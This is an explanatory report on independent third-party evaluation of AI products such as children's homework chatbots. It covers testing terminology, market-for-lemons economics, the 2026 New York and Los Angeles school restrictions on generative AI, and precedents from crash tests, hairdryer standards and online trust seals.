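# Independent Third-Party Evaluation of AI Products: The Standards and Access an Outside Evaluator Needs

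## What is independent evaluation of an AI product?

An AI product is a finished tool that people use, such as a chatbot that helps with homework, an app that offers mental health support, or software that drafts a doctor's notes. In an independent evaluation, an organization that neither makes nor buys the product tests how it behaves or how it affects its users, and reports the results.

Many of these products run on a large language model, which is software that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Many products can share one model, and the company whose name is on a product often rents the model from another company. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that advises parents on entertainment and technology, reports that over half of American teenagers already use AI tools for homework help.

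The nonprofit bases its approach to testing AI on crash-test ratings for cars, where an outside tester publishes results, buyers read them, and makers have a clear standard to meet. The comparison is inexact, partly because it is harder to say what is being tested in an AI product than in a car. In an invented example, a small company sells schools a chatbot that helps twelve-year-olds with maths, and pays a large AI developer to use the model inside it.

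### Maker, buyer and third party

The standard terms for who does a test come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that covers all kinds of testing and certification. A test is first-party when the provider of the thing being tested does it, second-party when someone with a user's interest does it, and third-party when the tester is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The small company does a first-party test if it runs its chatbot through a thousand algebra problems before launch, and a school district does a second-party test if it tries the chatbot in two classrooms before signing a contract.

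Under the ISO definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control is doing a first-party test. Usage elsewhere is looser. Some people would call that consultant a third party, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points out, while others would not call the work external because the company pays for it.

The ISO glossary lists consumer advocacy organisations and regulators as second parties because they represent users. On a strict reading, Common Sense Media, which calls its own assessments "independent, third-party evaluations", could therefore count as a second party. Most writing about AI ignores this classification, which is reasonable because a parent or head teacher values a third-party evaluator for being neither the maker nor the buyer.

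### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of how a model or product behaves or what effect it has. Asking the homework chatbot five hundred algebra questions and counting the wrong answers is an evaluation, whoever does it.

An audit examines whether a product or company meets stated criteria. Suppose the criterion is that the chatbot must alert a named adult whenever a child mentions self-harm. An auditor might send trial messages, but would also read the company's written procedure, look at records of past alerts and interview the person who receives them. An evaluation can therefore be part of an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025) defines evaluation as the underlying assessment that runs during an audit.

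Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the criteria are met. When the maker issues the same statement, the glossary's term is "declaration." A "certified safe" badge that the chatbot company designed and awarded to itself is a declaration. ISO notes that even a real certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own.

Authors define "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" differently, which can mislead buyers. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) interprets ISO's standards as reserving "audit" for an organisation's processes and "evaluation" for products, although the ISO glossary lists products and services among the things that can be audited. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" in almost the opposite way, to mean an examination of the technology, and uses "assurance" to cover both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A buyer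 who hears that a product "has had an audit" therefore learns very little without knowing what the auditor examined and against which criteria.

The criteria also matter because certification requires a standard fixed in advance. *Auditing large language models* (2023), a proposal for how such audits should work, separates compliance audits, which compare a thing with such a standard, from risk audits, which search more openly for what could go wrong. A risk audit may find a danger that nobody had thought to write a rule about, but it can't produce a pass because it has no fixed standard to meet.

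### The layers of a product

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. According to *Recital 97*, a model is an essential part of a system but becomes one only with further components, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction. It defines the model as the architecture plus the trained parameters (the numbers set during training), and the system as the model plus everything else, including whatever handles inputs and outputs. "System" in this legal sense is close to what a shopper would call the product.

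For the homework chatbot, "everything else" is a long list, and a fault can sit at any point on it.

| Layer | In the homework chatbot | A fault that could sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model that works out and words each reply | It makes mistakes with negative fractions |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the child types: give hints before answers, keep to schoolwork | The instructions cover maths and leave out what to do when a child is upset |
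| Filters | Separate checks that block or flag certain messages | They miss slang for self-harm, or block a biology question about reproduction |
| Memory | Notes that carry over from one session to the next | It keeps what the child let slip about a quarrel at home |
| Interface | The screen, the buttons, the tone of the prompts | A large "show me the answer" button sits beside every problem |
| Defaults | The settings that apply if nobody changes them | Hints-first mode starts switched off |
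| Age settings | How the product learns the user's age, and what it then changes | A child types a false birth year and gets the adult version |
| Support | Help pages, and a way to report a problem to a person | Reports go to an inbox that nobody reads |

The product's effect on a child's maths also depends on people who are not part of the product. One child tries each problem before asking the chatbot, while another pastes in the whole worksheet. A parent may read the weekly summary or delete it, and a teacher may not know that the class uses the chatbot.

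Different parties control different layers. The large developer trains the model, the small company writes the system prompt and designs the screen, and the school may choose some of the settings. It therefore matters which layer a fault lies in, and courts and regulators have already had to decide this. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than to the underlying model because it found that components they had added led the model to produce the material.

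In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI got the ban lifted by adding disclosures. These changed the product but not the model, which may still have contained the personal data.

The line between the layers is also sometimes unclear. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either "AI model" or "AI system". Fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training, is one difficult case. If the small company fine-tunes its rented model on its own worksheets, it has changed the model itself, and the AI Act allows that the modified model may count as a new one. Test results for the original would then be for a different model from the one the children use.

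### Who evaluates now

Several kinds of body already do outside evaluation of AI. They differ mainly in what they examine.

- Consumer bodies examine products. Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026 to test the AI that children use and publish the results, with some of its money coming from companies whose products it tests.
- Education certifiers, who grant seals to classroom software against published criteria, also examine products.
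- Hospital accreditors examine organisations. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026.
- Academic teams examine models or products, usually with no more access than an ordinary user or software developer has. Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, for instance, works with the Youth AI Safety Institute on mental health.
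- Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, sometimes before release.
- Frontier-model auditors such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular are private specialists who examine the same models, often with a focus on one kind of danger.

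Evaluation of frontier models is the most technically ambitious kind, and it differs greatly from evaluation of a homework chatbot. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed evaluations that draw on companies' non-public information and found that these concentrate on models' capabilities, above all on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and they put the dedicated workforce at probably a few hundred people, including both private specialists and government institutes. Some of them work for the evaluators they surveyed, which gives them inside knowledge of the field and an interest in its growth. A news report carried by KRDO, an American broadcaster, at the Institute's launch made a similar complaint on behalf of consumers, that existing AI safety organisations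 mostly study risks to society at large and few offer ratings for everyday use.

According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, its researchers map every feature that needs testing, then write to the chatbot as various teenagers, some curious, some vulnerable and some provocative. Where possible, they use child accounts with the age protections switched on. They often repeat a prompt because the same words can draw different replies. Product testing of this kind covers the model together with its filters, defaults and age settings, as a child would encounter them.

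The hospital certificate is the easiest of these to misread. It covers how a hospital manages AI, but a patient might take it as proof that the AI tools themselves have been tested. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The Joint Commission reviewed how the network manages safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. Its programme does not validate or certify individual products, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman adds that the programme does not judge whether a given use of AI is appropriate. The network says that it evaluates and monitors its AI tools itself. The testing of the tools is therefore second-party, and a third party checks that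 the hospital has sound arrangements for doing it.

### Three questions a buyer may ask

A school that asks for an independent evaluation of the homework chatbot may want to know whether the chatbot is safe, whether it works, or whether the company behind it is well run.

To find out whether a maths-tutoring chatbot is safe for children, testers can pose as children, try to draw out harmful replies, and see how it responds when a "child" says something alarming. It is harder to find out whether the chatbot works. Testers can check that its explanations are correct, but to measure whether pupils learn from it, an evaluator has to compare pupils who used it with similar pupils who did not, and see which group is better at solving equations unaided at the end of term. Evaluating the company's management requires documents and interviews, because testing the chatbot cannot show who approves updates,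 where the children's messages go, or what happened after the last complaint.

A product can do well in one kind of evaluation and badly in another. A chatbot that never says anything harmful may still complete students' worksheets for them, which would satisfy a safety tester but not a maths teacher. Tightening its filters might raise its safety score but make it useless for biology. How careful a company is also doesn't determine how good its tutor is, although a good tutor from a careless company may get worse after an update.

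*Auditing large language models* addresses a related problem by proposing three audits: one of the organisation that develops the model, one of the model before anyone builds on it, and one of each application built on top. It treats all three as necessary and says each should inform the others. The paper argues for this design but does not test it. The three audits also do not match the buyer's three questions one for one, since both the model and the application can be unsafe and both can fail to work. The design guards against what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is testing one part in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. A school makes this error if it reads a good score for the rented model as a good score for the homework chatbot.

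Common Sense Media comes closer than most evaluators to covering all of the buyer's questions in one assessment. Its principles for AI include keeping children safe, being effective, and being transparent and accountable, but it examines some of these in more depth than others. Its published questions on effectiveness are about whether the product does what its maker says it does, which can be answered without measuring what any child has learned. If the company doesn't reply to the researchers' request for information, they complete the assessment with only public documents about the company. The overall rating is a level of risk rather than an average across the principles, so a harmless chatbot that teaches nothing could in principle rate fairly well.

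## Why should families, schools and health services wait for outside testing?

A school considering a homework chatbot can buy it now or wait until an independent tester has published results. The argument for waiting starts with the difficulty of judging an AI product's quality, which buyers often can't do even after a year of use. Makers also have reason to exaggerate how good their products are. Without information they can trust, careful buyers will turn down good products along with bad ones, which also hurts the makers of the good ones.

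### What buyers cannot see

Before a school buys an AI product, it sees a demonstration and some sales documents, both prepared by the maker. A short trial will show whether the interface confuses twelve-year-olds, but not whether they know more algebra by the end of the school year.

Using a product for longer doesn't settle whether it is good either. Homework marks go up when a chatbot supplies the answers, so a bad product would also produce the improvement a parent is most likely to notice. Children also learn some algebra over a year whatever software they use. Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with car repairs and medical treatment.

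A district may not know whether students use the AI products it pays for. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two randomised trials in which 40% to 47% of students never used the AI tutoring platform and the others averaged two to five minutes a week.

Rare harms are even harder to notice. Suppose the homework chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10,000, and a child has 200 conversations with it in a year. A given family would have about a 2% chance of getting such a reply that year, so nearly every parent would truthfully say that the chatbot seems fine. In a district with 100,000 pupils, there would be about 2,000 dangerous replies, spread across so many homes and classrooms that perhaps nobody would notice a pattern. A tester who sends thousands of messages designed to provoke such replies has a much better chance of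 finding the fault.

A product's maker knows more about it than the buyer does, but also wants to make the sale. In an opinion piece for The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, Natalia Kucirkova and Michael Levine complain that companies often call their products "evidence-based" without any independent validation. They point out that a company can reach the lowest of the four evidence tiers in the main federal schools law by offering a rationale for its product's design, without anyone checking whether the reasoning is good. A company can also mislead buyers without lying, for example by running five studies and advertising only the one that went best.

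### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof worked out what happens to a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. In this invented example, all figures are per pupil per year.

| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the school | $30 | $5 |
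| Cost to the maker | $20 | $4 |

If schools could tell good chatbots from bad ones, they would buy the good ones at some price between $20 and $30, and both schools and makers would gain. Suppose instead that they can't, and half the chatbots on sale are good. A school will then pay no more than the average value, which is $17.50. At that price the maker of a good chatbot loses at least $2.50 per pupil, so it leaves the market or starts to make a cheaper, worse one. Schools realise that only bad chatbots are left and will pay at most $5. Good chatbots are no longer sold, although schools would have paid more for them than they cost to make.

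The outcome depends on the initial share of good chatbots, *q*. The average worth is 30*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which reaches $20 only when *q* is at least 0.6. If a bad chatbot does harm and is worth minus $10, *q* must be at least 0.75. When bad chatbots are harmful, schools buy nothing once the good makers have left.

An outside test can restore the market. If it adds $3 per pupil to the maker's costs, a good chatbot costs its maker $23 per pupil and can still sell for up to $30. This works only if bad chatbots fail the test and schools believe the result. A badge that a company awards to itself is useless because the maker of a bad chatbot can do the same. Badges from several rival certifiers are not much better. Kucirkova and Levine note that one American certifier may call a product "usable" while another finds it "pedagogically unsound".

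AI products fit Akerlof's model imperfectly. Software costs little to copy, so the maker of a good product may not need to withdraw it when prices fall. The maker is more likely to spend less on safety in the next version, since buyers can't see that spending. The model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but AI developers sometimes don't know how their own products will behave. Developers who don't know their product is good would not withdraw it for being underpriced, as sellers in the model do. Testing would inform these developers as well as buyers, which is another reason to do it.

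### "An essential prerequisite"

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Bruce Reed, who heads AI work at Common Sense Media and was a deputy chief of staff in Joe Biden's White House. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, that making AI safe for children is "an essential prerequisite if we're really going to adopt AI as a society". Otherwise, he said, people would reject it, set it aside or be miserable about it.

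In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) calls safety a prerequisite, but a product can be safe without outside testing. His case for testing rests on trust. He argues that the industry cannot set the standard for itself because people don't trust it to decide what is acceptable for children, and it isn't good at deciding. His slogan is "Don't trust — verify", and he supports it with the record of crash tests and other product testing. Reed's organisation would do the verifying, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

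Others with different interests agree that trust is lacking. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that AI is moving faster than the trust it needs. Microsoft responded by accepting a teachers' union's contract terms on safety and privacy. In medicine, a research network run from Stanford and Harvard has applied Reed's word to testing itself, calling better evaluation "the prerequisite for trustworthy clinical AI". *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, quotes that line.

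### Parents

A parent has no technical staff, can't negotiate the company's standard terms, and doesn't see much of what the child types. But a parent knows the child well and can delete an app right away.

Many families can no longer wait for outside testing because their teenagers already use AI products. Reed writes that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have used AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or confidant, and that more than half use them regularly. Published test results would still help these parents, but mostly in deciding which products their children should stop using or replace.

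### School districts

A school district has lawyers, technicians and bargaining power. It spends public money on children who have to attend and mostly cannot choose their software. According to a transcript published by the mayor's office, New York City council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints in a year from parents whose children were learning to read by talking into AI programs. He said the parents, teachers and principal at the school all disliked the programs, which a small group in the education department was pushing.

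Sometimes the district has little choice either. Google told school districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, according to Keierleber. Los Angeles and several other districts blocked Google search on school devices. Parents have now sued the company over the integration of its AI products in schools (Sanganeria, 2026, *Parents sue Google over ‘coerced’ AI product integration in schools*).

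Even the largest school district in the United States is not yet equipped to judge whether AI products work. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City's schools chancellor tells families that the city's software review covers data privacy and security. The review does not yet cover bias or instructional effectiveness, but the chancellor promises to build the capacity to check both.

A large buyer may know little about its supplier, as the Los Angeles school district found in 2024. That March it launched Ed, a chatbot built by a start-up called AllHere. Alberto Carvalho, then the superintendent, said Ed would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", as Education Week (2024) reported. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years. About three months after the launch, the district dropped AllHere, having already paid $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). The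 company had furloughed most of its staff, and it later went bankrupt.

A whistleblower from AllHere raised concerns about its handling of student data, and the district's inspector general opened an inquiry (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*). In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million (Fittes, 2024, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*). The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (KSTE, 2026) reported at the time that he denied wrongdoing and that prosecutors had not charged him.

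Kucirkova and Levine blame the affair on the absence of independent assessment, which is only partly convincing. According to ABC News' *Founder of artificial intelligence company used by schools in Los Angeles*, the district shut Ed down because the company collapsed financially, not because Ed failed a test. A product test could have covered Ed's answers and, with enough access, its handling of data, but not AllHere's accounts. If the prosecutors are right, AllHere misled investors about those accounts. An audit of the company might have caught the problem. The case is therefore good evidence that an enthusiastic district can misjudge a supplier, but weaker evidence that a product test would have protected it.

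### Health services

A wrong answer about a drug dose may not be as easy to correct as one about fractions, and patients usually don't know which software their clinic uses.

Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, a firm that advises technology and health companies, show why buyers often cannot assume that a regulator has already tested a product. Many health AI tools fall outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. Where the FDA does have authority, it can clear a tool even if the maker has not shown that patients do better. Some makers of mental health chatbots appear to avoid the process by describing their products as aids to "wellness". A 2025 report from a summit held by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which the lawyers cite, concluded that the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured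 because evaluation is very hard or because nobody requires it.

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale studied roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been clinically tested, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. One of the researchers said that if nobody tests an AI on people, "then people become the test". The finding is worrying, but it doesn't show that untested devices fail more often than tested ones, because that would also require knowing how many of the devices that were never recalled had gone untested.

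A large hospital can do some testing of its own, but a small clinic is little better equipped to do so than a parent. For this reason, the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration led from Duke University, has piloted a network to help health organisations that lack the staff to evaluate AI tools themselves.

### New York City and Los Angeles say no

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound on request. The two decisions, which commentators often mention together, differ in scope and in the reasons officials gave.

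| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils affected | Nearly 600,000, from two-year-olds to eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What is off limits | All software in which these pupils use generative AI; companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI on district devices, and on a pupil's own device while signed in to a district account |
| What remains | Five pilots for at most 50,000 high school pupils; career courses; tools for pupils with disabilities or learning English; lesson planning by teachers | Pupils' own devices otherwise; use by teachers |
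| Who decided | The mayor and the chancellor | Senior administrators, without a vote of the school board |
| Length | One school year | The 2026–27 school year, while the district reviews its policy |

In New York, lack of evidence was one of several stated reasons. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said at the press conference that, apart from company-sponsored research, "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school pupils (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He also cited privacy, companies' profit motive and children's need for human teachers. The chancellor's written policy relies on the last of these reasons, citing child development as the basis for the rule in younger grades, and does not mention a lack of studies.

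The mayor's remark is stronger than some summaries of the research. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, with some studies finding that personalised AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Stanford SCALE reports that tutoring results were strongest where AI supported human tutors and much less convincing where AI tutored alone.

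In Los Angeles, the official reason for barring students from using AI was instead screen time. Administrators acted in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit it, and board members learned of the ban at a committee meeting, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). The June resolution had set no limits on students' use of AI, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay while the district reviewed "instructional use and safeguards" (*LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*, 2026). The argument that nobody had yet proved the technology safe or good for learning came from campaigners for the ban.

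Neither district has promised to let a product back in once it passes a third-party test. New York says products must meet its own standards, and an advisory coalition will report in April 2027. In Los Angeles, a committee will make recommendations to the board by the end of the school year.

The lemons argument therefore explains only part of what happened. New York chose five tools for high schools and ordered schools to switch off the AI in about 38 other products that did not meet its standards, or to drop the product if that was impossible. For younger children, though, it ruled out all generative AI, including any good reading tutors along with the bad ones. Better test results might have changed that decision if missing evidence was the main reason for it, but they could have done little to change a belief that young children should learn from people.

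### What waiting costs

If a product works, pupils or patients go without it for every year spent waiting for outside testing. Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, makes this case in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (October 2026). His example is Amira, a program that listens to young children read aloud and flags signs of reading difficulty. New Mexico, whose fourth graders have the lowest reading scores in the country, adopted it statewide in 2025.

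The state's previous computer-based test had flagged up to 45% of first graders as showing signs of dyslexia, Casap writes, often because English was not their first language. Amira flagged 16.7%, which is in line with national estimates. If the old test really was that inaccurate, staying with it also carried a risk, because schools were giving scarce help to children who did not need it. But a plausible total doesn't prove that Amira flags the right children. To establish that, someone would have to compare its result for each child with a specialist's diagnosis. Casap accepts that parents may fairly ask what happens to recordings of their children's voices and whether the software can handle accents.

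Casap says the New York and Los Angeles policies were aimed at chatbots and warns that they could also restrict reading software. This had already happened in New York, where an adviser to the mayor said at the press conference that schools would switch off Amira's AI as well.

Waiting may also hurt some children more than others. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, said that middle- and upper-income children would learn to use AI anyway while "the poor kids in New York City" would suffer (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). He spoke before all the details of the policy were out, and his point depends on the products being good, since children are better off without bad ones.

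The more harm a bad product could do, the surer a buyer should be that a product is good before adopting it untested. Let *b* be the benefit of a good product, *h* the harm from a bad one and *p* the chance that an untested product is good. Leaving the price aside, adopting now beats waiting, on average, when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which is when *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*). To take invented figures, if the benefit is $30 and the harm is $10, the chance has to be above 25%. If the harm is $1,000, as it easily could be in a clinic, the chance has to be above 97%. On these figures, a school could reasonably try a product that is as likely to be bad as good, while a clinic should refuse one that has a 95% chance of being good. A school that can stop after a bad month has less to lose than one that signs a five-year contract.

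Testers can look for dangerous replies within weeks, but Reed himself says we will not know for a while what AI does to learning and cognitive development. A school that insists on answers to both may wait for years. Casap calls for scepticism that separates products with evidence from those without, which is close to what supporters of outside testing want, but he objects to blanket bans in the meantime.

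Many people have not waited. Miami-Dade's school district began giving Google's Gemini chatbot to more than 100,000 high school pupils in 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Neither the district nor those users had a shared outside test to wait for. Reed's "prerequisite" is plainly false if it means that people won't use AI until someone has shown that it is safe for children. It is more plausible as a claim about willing acceptance, especially by institutions that choose on behalf of other people. People can use AI heavily and still be deeply uneasy about it, and his own organisation's survey found that American parents think it wrong to use AI in the classroom by 52% to 32%.

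Some of those parents would object however well a product did in tests. Reed told Hendrix that parents and children in the survey both expected AI to make homework easier or do it for the children, which alarmed the parents and pleased the children. A trial showing that pupils learn more might win over some of these parents, but not those who think a nine-year-old should struggle through a problem with a teacher and a pencil. Campaigners have also asked for pauses of a fixed length. Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026) mentions a petition for a two-year pause in New York and an open letter calling for a five-year pause nationally.

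## Has outside testing made other products safer and more trusted?

The lemons argument for outside testing depends on bad products failing the test and on buyers believing the results. Each condition needs its own evidence, because buyers may trust a badge that almost any product could earn. Car crash tests, the precedent that supporters of AI testing like best, have a good record, but online privacy seals have a poor one.

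### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. A company is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable, whether or not other people trust it. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. O'Neill concludes that audit is worth having only if it helps people tell who deserves their trust.

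A badge on the homework chatbot could reassure every parent in a district even if the chatbot kept giving dangerous replies. A survey of those parents would then make the badge look like a success. O'Neill rejects this kind of reasoning, comparing it to the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

According to O'Neill, audit is meant to give organisations a reason to behave better and to give non-experts evidence they can use. It can do one without the other. A long technical report, for example, might push a company to fix its chatbot but be too technical for parents to use. O'Neill suspects that unusable evidence partly explains why polls showed trust falling over two or three decades of stricter accountability, though she says hardly anyone has investigated this.

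### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, began rating cars in 1995. IIHS's *About our tests* describes its original test, in which a car hits a barrier with a crushable aluminium honeycomb face at 40 mph. It is called an "offset test" because the barrier overlaps only 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. Less of the car's structure absorbs the energy than in a full-width crash, so the cabin is more likely to cave in.

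Engineers then look at how far the cabin collapsed, what the sensors in a crash-test dummy recorded, and how the dummy moved. Greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees marks whatever they hit. The car gets a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS buys its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, but it bases some ratings on test data from automakers, which it checks first.

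When the offset test began, most cars were rated poor or marginal, and all are now rated good on the original version. When IIHS introduced a side-impact test in 2003, about one car in five did well, and nearly all current designs do. Cars could have improved for other reasons, since government standards and airbag technology were advancing over the same years.

A harder test that IIHS added in 2012 provides better evidence that makers respond to the tests, though they responded too narrowly. In this test, only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, again on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 makers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards. IIHS also took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side, where only one did well enough for a good rating.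 The worst, a Toyota RAV4, caved in up to 13 inches further than it had on the driver's side.

General progress in car design would have protected both front seats. Carmakers had strengthened the side IIHS tested, and IIHS says it had encouraged this as a quick first step. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and most vehicles now do well there too.

A good rating is useful to a driver only if it predicts what happens on the road. IIHS has checked its ratings against records of real crashes.

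| Test | Crashes compared | Drivers of good-rated vehicles, against poor-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Offset front (1995) | Head-on, between similar vehicles | 46% less likely to die |
| Side (2003) | Left-side crashes | 70% less likely to die |
| Small overlap, driver's side (2012) | All frontal crashes | 12% less likely to die |

The figure for the small overlap test is low partly because the researchers had to include many crashes that the test does not imitate. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal crash records do not identify small overlap crashes.

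An earlier study of the offset test, Farmer (2005), *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, compared drivers whose cars had hit each other, so both had been in the same crash. In head-on crashes, the odds of death were about 74% lower for the driver of a good-rated car than for the driver of a poor-rated one. The estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from 28% to 91%. Across all crashes between two similar vehicles, the difference was 34% and not statistically significant.

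The total number of lives saved is harder to establish. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, put it at 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. For each test and year they calculated

lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

where *D* is the number of deaths in the relevant kind of crash, *E* is the proportion by which the death rate is lower in good-rated vehicles than in the rest, *G* is the share of rated vehicles on the road that rate good, and *G*₀ is what that share was at the start. For belted occupants in side crashes, they estimated *E* at 0.47. In an invented year with 1,000 such deaths, if the good share had risen from 20% to 90%, the formula would give 570 lives saved.

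The formula attributes the whole rise in *G* to the ratings, as if no maker would otherwise have built a stronger car. The three researchers, who work for IIHS, argue from the timing of government rules and tests that this is roughly right. Leaving out vehicles without certain safety features changed their total only modestly. But in its 2024 count of lives saved by vehicle technology, the federal road safety agency attributed lives saved to ratings only for the first few years of the government's programme, because later improvements overlapped with others it had already counted. Schumacher and colleagues allowed for lower seat belt use in worse-rated cars, but not for drivers' ages or the weight of the vehicles. The ratings probably saved many thousands of lives, but the method can't support a figure nearly as exact as 48,352.

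Reed uses crash testing to argue for AI testing, but two of his claims are imprecise. He credits IIHS with half a century of crash-test ratings, but the government's programme is closer to that age. He also cites America's low traffic death rate, which depends on roads and drivers as well as cars. Farmer and Lund (2006), in *Trends Over Time in the Risk of Driver Death*, estimated that without better vehicle designs, drivers' risk of death would have fallen until 1993 and then risen. Cars became safer while driving conditions became more dangerous, so the national death rate is a poor measure of what testing achieved.

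### Hairdryers

Reed's other example is the hairdryer. He writes that electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years after Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private safety-testing organisation, toughened its standard in the early 1990s. Pollitzer's (2011) staff briefing in *Substantial Product Hazard List* gives matching figures from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had reports of 91 deaths from 1984 to 1990, or 13 a year, and of one from 1998 to 2004. Reed leaves out the seven years in between, when there were 12 deaths.

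A longer series in the Federal Register's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) gives a better idea of what happened.

| Years | UL's requirement for a dryer that falls into water | Reported electrocutions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–86 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–90 | Must not electrocute anyone if switched off but plugged in | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–97 | Must not electrocute anyone, switched on or off | 12 | 1.71 |
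| 1998–2007 | The same, with most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

Makers met the requirement by building a circuit breaker into the plug, which cuts the power in a fraction of a second. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) estimates that the requirement reduced the death rate by 96.6% and prevented about 280 deaths by 2007. The estimate accounts for the number of dryers in use and for the spread of protective wall sockets, which would have prevented some deaths anyway.

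Reed is therefore right that a shared standard nearly ended these deaths, but it did so by requiring a particular safety device. UL's standard was voluntary, yet the Commission oversaw about 30 recalls of dryers without the device, and officials seized shipments at ports. By 2011 more than 95% of dryers on sale complied. An AI tester would lack such a device, because nobody knows of a part that would make dangerous replies from a chatbot almost impossible.

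### Online trust seals

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and it installed the programs the sites offered to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

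Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The gap remained after adjusting for the sites' popularity and type, and when the comparison was limited to sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the good sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the bad ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal, although nearly 95% of certified sites were good.

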